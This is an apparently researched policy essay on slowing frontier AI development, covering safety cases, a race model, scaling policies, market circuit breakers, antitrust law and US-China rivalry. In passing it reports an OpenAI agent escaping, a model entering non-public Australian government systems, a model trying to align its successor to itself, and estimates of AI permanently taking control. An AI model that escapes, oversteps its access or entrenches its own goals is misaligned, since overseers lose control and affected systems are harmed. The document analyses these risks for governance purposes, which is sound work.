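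Under this estimate, progress that would have taken three months takes 18. This isn't directly comparable with the smaller slowdown from a 15% cap, because the analysis freezes computing power both with and without the cut, while a company under a percentage cap can keep adding chips. Going from 64% to 15% is also a smaller cut, only about fourfold. The analysis relies on much of the same model as the project's other estimates, so it doesn't independently support them.

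### Safety-case approval

Under safety-case approval, the length of a slowdown depends on evidence. A company must show that it can continue safely, and must stop if reviewers are not convinced. OpenAI wants safety documentation for frontier training. It treats full safety cases as a goal because new abilities can emerge unpredictably as models improve, which makes it hard to meet the standards of evidence used in aviation or nuclear power.

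OpenAI has also proposed shared checks at successive levels of capability, the first of which would test how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other tests to decide when a model reaches each level. OpenAI has not decided where to set the first level or what a company would have to do to pass.

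Lifland and colleagues give the best argument for approval, although they see serious problems with it. A constant compute cap gains most of its time while AI is still relatively weak, but people need time more when AI is close to being dangerous, partly because they can then study more relevant models and use better AI assistants. Approval can allow safe progress early and stop unsafe progress later.

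Requiring a reviewer's approval can reward better corrections. If a company catches a model trying to align its successor to itself, a cap gives the company more time but does not require it to stop using that model, whereas a reviewer could. The company would also have a reason to choose a safer design, even one that needed ten times as much computing power, if this was the quickest way to get approval.

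Westover thinks this would fail in practice for two main reasons. One is that a rule about dangerous deployments takes effect too late, because thieves could steal an almost dangerous model, or the methods for building it, before the company asked to deploy anything. Westover compares the rule to driving toward a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may not work as well as expected. A promise to stop later is also less convincing to rivals than slowing down now.

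This objection is weaker against OpenAI's proposal, which requires documentation before training continues. A safety case could also cover theft. If reviewers had to approve each stage of training and consider the company's security, they could act well before deployment.

Westover's other objection is harder to answer. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so reviewers would have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them for approval. Westover expects them to approve dangerous models, which would then have an official endorsement. Reviewers could also favor some companies over others, or delay AI for too long.

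The September incident gives some support to each side. A central assumption in OpenAI's safety case was false, and the company learned this only when an agent escaped. But because OpenAI had written the assumption down, it knew which other runs depended on it and what to test before restarting. A safety case can help people correct mistakes even when it cannot prove that a model is safe.

Numerical limits would still require judgment. Lifland and colleagues imagine independent assessors limiting each of three companies to about a 1% risk per month of AI permanently taking control. If all three ran at that limit for 18 months, the combined risk would be about 42%. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours. The assessors might find it very hard to tell a 1% risk from a 5% one, and at 5% the combined risk over the same 18 months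 would be about 94%.

Westover would begin with rules that are easier to check, such as a six-month wait before a new model may help with AI research, while researchers learn to assess risk properly. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that a complete pause too early may add no time in the period when time matters most, and would stop people from learning when that period will come. It argues instead for caps or taxes that governments can adjust. A waiting period is also adjustable, and safety cases could help decide its length. If reviewers could lengthen the six months but not shorten them, a company could not use a weak safety case to start using its model for AI research sooner.

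## Whether slowdowns survive commercial competition

A company that adopts a waiting period or a staged rollout loses some sales or research speed, and its rivals may gain what it loses. If they do, the company will be tempted to shorten the delay, which would leave people less time to correct its models' objectives.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this temptation mathematically. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum m, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

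A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers another team's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, m and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. It also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. Because the gain is larger than the loss, both teams keep cutting until the two are equal, which happens at a safety level of 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%.

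With both teams cutting safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50% chance of success, so its expected value is 0.25. That value would have been 0.5 if both had kept to total safety. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares real AI companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting although both would do better if they cooperated.

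With n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, safety settles at m/(e × n), or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Adding teams lowers it because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory more dangerous. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when m is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
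|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak, to compensate. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is only 0.3. If it took more precautions, the second-place team would gain by cutting its own and overtaking.

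Adding teams can occasionally lower the risk of disaster. If capability matters much more than cutting corners, and each team knows only its own capability, more teams make it more likely that a capable and careful one will win. With m at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI similarly promised to stop competing with a careful project that comes close to AGI first and start assisting it.

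The model predicts that companies will drop precautions when rivals are close, and keep them when they have a comfortable lead or can trust the others. Its percentages are not forecasts, because the teams choose their safety level only once, know exactly how risky each choice is, and cannot make binding agreements. The winner also takes everything, whereas real AI companies sell rival products for years and can restore precautions they have dropped. The result about knowledge applies to what is known of the teams' capabilities, so it is not in itself an argument against embedded evaluators, who would report mainly on precautions.

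### Chatbots that waited for ChatGPT

Google had capable chatbots well before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It announced Meena in January 2020 and its successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but offered the public only limited trials. After ChatGPT's launch, Google's leaders told staff that the company had more reputation to lose than a startup and had to move more carefully. Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, 68 days after the launch. It opened Bard to the public in March 2023, about 22 months after announcing LaMDA and less than four months after ChatGPT's launch.

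The delay let OpenAI shape how the public understood the product. It also led two of the chatbot's main creators, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, to leave Google in 2021 after the company declined to release their work. They founded Character.AI, and in 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license its technology and bring the two men back. Besides caution, Google probably had a commercial reason to wait, since a chatbot that answers questions directly threatens the advertising beside search results.

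Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that the company chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and began to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Claude came out in March 2023, after a delay of about a year. Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot. In the race model it would then have received nothing, but by June 2026 it was a market-leading company, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026).

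So a single launch ended both delays within four months. Competition may have sped up that launch. According to The New York Times' *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023), some people at OpenAI worried that rivals would release their own chatbots first. If that worry was decisive, companies that held products back still added to the pressure to launch, because others knew or guessed what they had.

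A few months later, the 2023 open letter asked every company to pause its largest training runs for six months. Felstead notes that no lab did and suggests that none could be confident the others would pause too.

### Promises to stop

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The promise lasted 29 months, and Anthropic announced no pause under it in that time, so nobody found out how much keeping it would have hurt the company's business in a hard case.

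In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise with a weaker one, to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The revised policy closely matches the race model, in which a leader can take precautions only while it is ahead. By June, according to Felstead, the company was saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

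OpenAI's 2025 clause on rivals permits the company to relax its own requirements, but it has not by itself slowed anyone or ended a slowdown. Critics feared it would let the least careful developer set everyone's standards. Before using the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed, admit publicly that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's policy had included a similar provision since 2024.

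These conditions make the clause better than its reputation, but they would not stop safeguards from gradually weakening. Suppose a company always keeps its safeguards 10% stronger than those of its least careful rival. If the rival's safeguards fall from 80 to 40 on some scale, the company may lower its own from 88 to 44 and still call itself more protective. The requirement not to add meaningfully to overall risk ought to prevent this, but the company itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

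### The autumn of 2026

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 ended when the company was satisfied with its repairs, and Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks even though no rival agreed to do the same. These slowdowns contradict the most pessimistic version of the race model. But they were short, and both companies kept selling their existing models. The 2022 delays kept a whole product off the market, which made a rival's launch much more damaging.

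Anthropic slowed down more in the months after it weakened its promise than in the 29 months before. The absolute promise would have required a stop of unknown length when stopping would have hurt the company most. Managers can estimate what a six-week delay will cost and choose when to take it. Companies may therefore find it easier to carry out short delays than to keep a commitment to stop altogether, but short delays give people less time to correct the AI's objectives.

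In August, Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reported that the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, saw almost weekly releases from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta as a sign of healthy competition. On September 12 the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's call to slow down, but the pace of releases did not obviously fall afterwards. On November 18 Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behavior, but soon began selling a replacement.

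Releases are a poor measure of pacing, because many new models are cheaper versions of old ones. A company could also release something every week while delaying its most important training run. Still, if the September statements had led to a substantial shared slowdown, the release calendar is one of the first places customers would have noticed it.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies more careful. In what he calls the "Race to the Top", one company shows that a responsible practice is possible. Recruits, customers and the media then favor that company, and its rivals adopt the practice to keep up. He does not use the term to mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

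Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media.

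The mechanism is plausible, since good AI researchers are scarce and companies compete hard for them. But the claim comes from a chief executive whose company benefits if people believe it, and he does not name the practices or the companies. There is firmer evidence in the public record. Within eight months of Anthropic's scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a broadly similar framework. After Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, a White House accord advocated similar steps for the whole industry, although that is government pressure rather than market pressure.

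Mowshowitz likes the hiring effect, but he points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may cite a practice they don't much care about. Other companies would then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. He still thinks the results are usually good, and the false impression could make rivals more careful than the market requires.

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic tries to stay at the front to move other companies toward better practices, but this also draws them into a faster race toward superintelligence. Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, that leading speeds up the field, and that a company can have the same kind of influence from behind, though less strongly. Mowshowitz takes this last point as a reason not to lead. Amodei could reply that the extra influence is worth the extra speed, but he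 estimates neither, so the argument depends on how much one trusts Anthropic's judgment.

Researchers can also prefer to work for companies that release products quickly. Shazeer and De Freitas left Google because it was too slow to release what they had built, and the money Google spent to bring them back could have funded a good deal of safety research.

Companies seem to copy practices that are visible and take fairly little effort. Publishing a framework takes some staff time and reassures customers. A delay makes those customers wait, and they may buy from somebody else. This fits the history of the scaling policies, in which writing a framework became common but companies qualified or dropped the promise to stop. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a good test. If other companies adopt one without a law requiring it, and especially if they mention recruits or customers as a reason,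 the race to the top will have produced a slowdown.

### Five seconds in Chicago

Financial exchanges have experimented with delays for decades and record events to a fraction of a second. Their experience is useful here because traders, like AI companies, can shift their business or attention to wherever things move fastest.

On May 6, 2010, an American investment firm began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the joint report of the two American market regulators, describes the computer program that sold them. It was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, which was a badly incomplete objective. When fast traders began passing contracts among themselves, the volume rose, so the program sold faster into a falling market.

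At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat and more buyers appeared. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. Nobody had revised the program's objective during the halt, and it went on selling for several more minutes. The halt gave buyers time to come back, which was enough to break the spiral. This is only one case, and the price might have turned anyway, but the timing suggests that the halt helped.

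The halt did not cover individual shares, which trade on many exchanges. Some kept falling after the futures began to recover, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those a few minutes earlier. The New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trading in a volatile share, but traders could send their orders to other exchanges that were still trading normally. Within weeks, regulators approved halts for individual shares that applied on every American exchange at once. Price limits that also applied on all exchanges later replaced these halts.

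Market-wide circuit breakers have lasted longest. American regulators approved them in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Under the present rules, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 stops share trading on all American exchanges for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020. No exchange lost customers to a rival by obeying, because its rivals had to stop too.

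A rule that applies to every company can still fail if it is badly designed. In January 2016 China introduced circuit breakers that halted stock trading when the market moved 5%, and again at 7%. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before a halt could stop them, and the regulator suspended the rule that week. AI companies that expected a pause at some level of capability might likewise rush to finish what they could beforehand.

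### Delays that one exchange adopts alone

The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) by sending them through 38 miles of coiled fiber. It tracks prices on other exchanges without that delay, so when a price changes elsewhere, it can update certain waiting orders before a faster trader takes advantage of the old price. IEX has kept the delay since it opened in 2013 because it attracts investors who dislike such trades. Competition has rewarded this delay only on a small scale, since IEX handles only a few percent of American share trading and the rest still happens at full speed. A smaller exchange belonging to the New York Stock Exchange's owner adopted the same delay in 2017 and dropped it in 2019.

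The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a delay for the whole market in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). They studied brief price differences between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. A trader who spots a difference can buy in one place and sell in the other. Traders spent enormous sums on doing this faster, including about $300 million on a cable that cut three milliseconds from the round trip between the two cities. Between 2005 and 2011, the time a typical price difference lasted fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from catching one hardly changed and went to whoever was fastest.

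They think the cause is that exchanges process orders one at a time, so a trader who is a microsecond ahead can win everything. They propose collecting orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matching them at a single price. A trader who is a tenth of a millisecond faster would benefit from that speed only when news arrived in the last tenth of a millisecond of the interval, or about one time in a thousand. Otherwise, traders would have to compete on price.

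AI companies could release frontier models only on fixed dates, perhaps four times a year. A company would then gain nothing by cutting its tests short by a week, unless it needed that week to meet the date. Companies could still race internally, as they could under any limit that applies only to releases.

Exchanges have had little reason to make such a change themselves. They earn money by selling faster connections and data, and traders would buy less of both if speed mattered less. AI companies also profit from speed, by selling better models sooner, so they too may be slow to adopt a rule that would benefit them collectively.

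A trading delay can end even when traders have no way around it. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches for many years, every five seconds by the end of 2014, and no faster local exchange traded its listed shares. On March 23, 2020, the exchange nevertheless switched to continuous trading, largely to match major markets abroad. The switch came during the pandemic crash, so it is difficult to tell from prices before and after whether investors gained or lost by it.

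Delays imposed on everyone seem to last longer than those one exchange adopts alone, and they slow much more of the market. But the authority imposing them may choose a bad rule, as in China, or change its mind, as in Taiwan. A delay at one exchange can survive if it offers something some customers want, but the rest of the market carries on as before. The comparison with AI is limited because a trading halt usually lasts minutes and anyone can see whether an exchange has stopped, whereas a pause in AI research might last months and a company could secretly break it.

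### Why companies may not simply agree

Companies could escape the race by slowing down together, but in the United States this may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts condemn a few kinds without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are a classic example, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors not to develop or release products.

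The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. In one proposal that Felstead discusses, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low because there is no agreement, but there is also little reason to expect the others to follow. If each separately hires the same auditor, and the auditor triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. A formal pact with penalties carries the most legal risk. A plaintiff would try to prove an illegal agreement using the same commitments, notifications, verification and penalties that would make a pause hold.

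Safety may not be a defense if companies are sued under antitrust law for agreeing to slow deployment. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good. A judge might treat AI differently because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product. But companies that lost could owe three times the damages, and even those that won might spend years in court. State attorneys general can also sue when the federal government chooses not to.

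Within a week of Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly on September 12, when the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals. They also argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements.

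The case looks difficult to win on those statements alone, since a company can endorse an idea without promising a competitor that it will carry it out. The rapid releases of the following weeks would also help the companies argue that they never cut output, though they are awkward for supporters of pacing. But the suit may still discourage cooperation. If public endorsements can get a company sued, its lawyers will be even more nervous about private meetings to set a schedule.

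### Exemptions, guidance and mandates

Amodei had foreseen the problem. He asked the government to help companies talk to one another, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. Both can be right, because a company can make its own models safer and publish the evidence without agreeing on anything with its rivals, whereas a common speed limit would require an agreement.

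Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had already secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026. In March, Felstead had suggested in Lawfare that Congress could protect safety work specifically, perhaps on the model of an existing exemption that lets companies share information about cybersecurity threats. That model would suit the exchange of test results and incident reports, but it is less suited to an agreement to delay products, because such an agreement restricts what customers can buy.

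The Trump administration reacted coldly. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes Ferguson, who was giving his personal opinion, as saying that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He thinks the regulations would keep out new competitors while the exemption would let the established companies cooperate. By October, companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

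Critics on the other side of politics also distrusted the companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, dismissed a pledge by AI leaders to police themselves and called on Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Their suspicion is well founded, since industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that keep competitors out. In the race model, however, the teams are better off with total safety than with the outcome of competition. An agreement can serve the companies' interests and make everyone else safer, so the companies' support for one is weak evidence either way.

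The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust specialists from across the political spectrum how the law should treat an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which it states whether it would challenge a planned arrangement, or ask the Federal Trade Commission for an advisory opinion. One respondent preferred guidance because relying on existing principles alone might lead officials to weigh safety against competition, a task outside their remit and expertise. Another thought that the companies' incentives were the real problem and that the government should regulate frontier AI before it causes harm. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing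 law gives companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

Guidance would probably be enough for shared tests, common reporting of incidents and perhaps a common auditor. It would do less for a slowdown. The Justice Department can tell companies in a letter what it intends to do, but the letter does not bind state attorneys general or subscribers, so it could not have ruled out the September lawsuit.

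A legal mandate would solve more of the problem. Felstead argues that if Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a certain threshold, or to wait before using a new model in research, the antitrust difficulty would largely disappear, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Amodei's November outline, which includes a compulsory waiting period and a power to block dangerous training, is a mandate of this kind. Such a mandate would also change the race, because a company that waited 60 days would know that its American rivals had to wait too, much as exchanges all halt trading together after a 7% fall.

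A mandate also partly answers the critics' objections, because Congress, not the companies, would set the terms, and outsiders could check compliance openly. Ferguson's worry about new competitors would remain, but lawmakers could reduce it by applying the mandate only to the few companies at the frontier. They would still have to choose a suitable waiting period, keep it in force when the companies complained, and decide what to do about developers outside American law.

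## Whether slowdowns survive rivalry between states

An American law could make every American company wait, but it would not bind a Chinese one. If the United States slows down alone, the time it gains depends on how far ahead it is and how much China's progress depends on American work.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose one country is 8 months ahead of a rival that advances at the same speed. If the leader halves its speed and the rival does not, the rival gains half a month on it every month, and the lead is gone in 16 months. But if half of the rival's progress comes from copying the leader, that part of its progress also halves, and the rival slows to three quarters of its former speed. It then gains a quarter of a month every month, and the lead lasts 32 months.

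These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. If the lead is L months, d is the share of the rival's progress that depends on copying, and the leader slows to a fraction v of its full speed, the lead lasts

L / ((1 − d)(1 − v)) months.

For a lead of 8 months, this gives:

| Share of the rival's progress that depends on copying | Lead lasts, leader at half speed | Lead lasts, leader stopped |
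|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16 months | 8 months |
| 25% | 21 months | 11 months |
| 50% | 32 months | 16 months |
| 75% | 64 months | 32 months |

A partial slowdown lasts longer than a stop but gains no more time overall. If a leader is 16 months ahead and stops, a rival working at full speed catches up in 16 months. If the leader instead works at half speed, the rival takes 32 months to catch up, but the leader does 16 months' work in that time, so its own development is still delayed by only 16 months. The leader can only choose which stage of development gets the extra months.

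The share that depends on copying would change over time. For some time after a slowdown began, Chinese companies could keep learning from American models already on sale, so the slowdown would affect them late. As they closed the gap, they would have less left to copy.

### How far ahead the United States is

Lifland and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China in AI capabilities by about 4 to 8 months. They think China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from using algorithms Americans discovered and from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A one-year catch-up time would imply that a third of China's progress depends on American work if the lead is 8 months, and two thirds if it is 4. The estimates of the lead and the catch-up time are both judgments by people who favor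 slowing down.

Early in 2026 the research group Epoch AI reached a similar figure for the lead itself. It estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. These comparisons rely on released models, so they understate the lead if American companies keep more of their best work in-house than Chinese companies do.

There is less agreement about how much distillation contributes. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), an American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese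 developers said it was one factor among several. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an obvious reason to prefer its own version. The disagreement matters because, in the table, a stop gains 11 months if a quarter of the rival's progress depends on copying and 32 months if three quarters does.

Preventing a rival from copying its models would help the leader more than giving the rival less to copy. If American companies could block copying completely, a rival that relied on it for half its progress would slow to half speed. The leader could then halve its own speed without losing any of its lead. No company can block all copying, since anyone with access to a model can record its answers, but even partial success would make a slowdown last longer.

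### Whether slowing down lets China win

The American government's main objection to slowing down is that China would take the lead. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called this America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). President Trump has resisted calls to slow down for the same reason, according to an Associated Press report (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*).

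Lifland and colleagues reply that a domestic slowdown would slow China as well, and that the United States could speed up again if China was about to overtake it. China might also choose to follow, because its leaders want AI to be safe too. Even if it did not follow at first, the experience would help set up an international system later.

The plan to speed up again depends on American officials recognizing the right moment. They might wait too long, since a Chinese company could keep its best model secret. They might also panic and end the slowdown too early. In January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day because of the success of DeepSeek's R1 model, even though American companies still had the strongest models. Most governments would find it hard to maintain a slowdown through a shock like that.

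Weak security is a better argument for slowing down. Lifland and colleagues point out that American companies are far from able to protect their models from a powerful state's intelligence services. If Chinese spies could steal every new American model within a month, America's lead would be no more than a month, however fast its companies trained. A country that slowed training while rushing to improve security could therefore reach dangerous capabilities later but with a larger lead.

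People who accept all this and agree about China may still disagree about whether slowing down is worth the risk, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. As an example, Lifland and colleagues suppose that racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of AI permanently taking control, and that regulation could cut this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead. If, as a critic might argue, slowing down also made China 20 percentage points more likely to lead, it would still be worthwhile unless a Chinese lead was more than 1.75 times as bad as losing control to AI. But if slowing down cut the risk of losing control from 4% to 2%, with the same effect on China's chances, it would be worthwhile only if a Chinese lead was less than a tenth as bad as losing control.

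### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Such controls slow the part of a rival's progress that does not depend on copying the leader. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half of the rival's progress depends on copying, and that the controls slow the other half by a quarter. With the leader at half speed, the rival gains on it by an eighth of a month each month instead of a quarter, so the eight-month lead lasts 64 months instead of 32.

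China is short of computing power. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

Chinese companies have partly avoided the controls by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required a license for advanced chips that go into data centers supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to rented chips abroad entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business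 Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). That would be a larger slowdown than any American company has accepted for itself, but whether it happens depends on how strictly officials grant licenses. American policy has also been unsteady. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a much better chip than the ones it could sell there before.

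Export controls on chips may make an agreement with China harder to reach. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". American officials took a similar approach in September 2026 by keeping chips out of their AI talks with China, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. This can work for modest agreements, but if the United States wanted China to slow its own companies, China would very likely ask for chips in return. American negotiators would then have to decide whether they valued a verified limit on Chinese AI more than keeping China short of chips. The shortage also encourages Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, whose chips would be harder for foreign inspectors to count than Nvidia's.

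### What the two governments have agreed

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI.) Under the accord, as Mascellino (2026) describes it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company that trains or deploys frontier models should monitor their capabilities and alignment during training and use, and should make sure that the models do not hack into systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, an independent outsider should check them again, and a board committee should oversee the results and see that the company fixes any problems.

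The accord could help people find and correct a bad objective sooner, especially as it covers models still in training. But it doesn't limit how fast a company may go, and it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On the same occasion, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centers and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

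Trump's statements about AI changed considerably that autumn. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). These statements are hard to combine into one policy, although Trump has been consistent about not falling behind China. A limit that bound both countries would meet that objection, but a limit on the United States alone might not.

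The two governments took a small step together in September, when President Xi Jinping visited Washington. They agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up what the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House text beside the Chinese version. The two are nearly identical, except that the Chinese one calls the technology AI. *Urgent* (2026), an announcement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also mentions the talks and the channel.

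Chinese officials have spoken warmly of cooperation in general terms. Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Xi said the technology must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026), but neither remark commits China to a slower pace.

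A channel for reporting AI incidents between states could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. If an American model entered a Chinese ministry's systems in the same way, officials there might reasonably take it for an American attack. A quick message through the channel could explain what had happened, but it would help only if the officials believed it.

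EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that, as of November 17, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel, which incidents either side must report, or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared answers, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Each government also has a reason to keep quiet about a serious incident, because reporting it would reveal its own models' capabilities to its rival.

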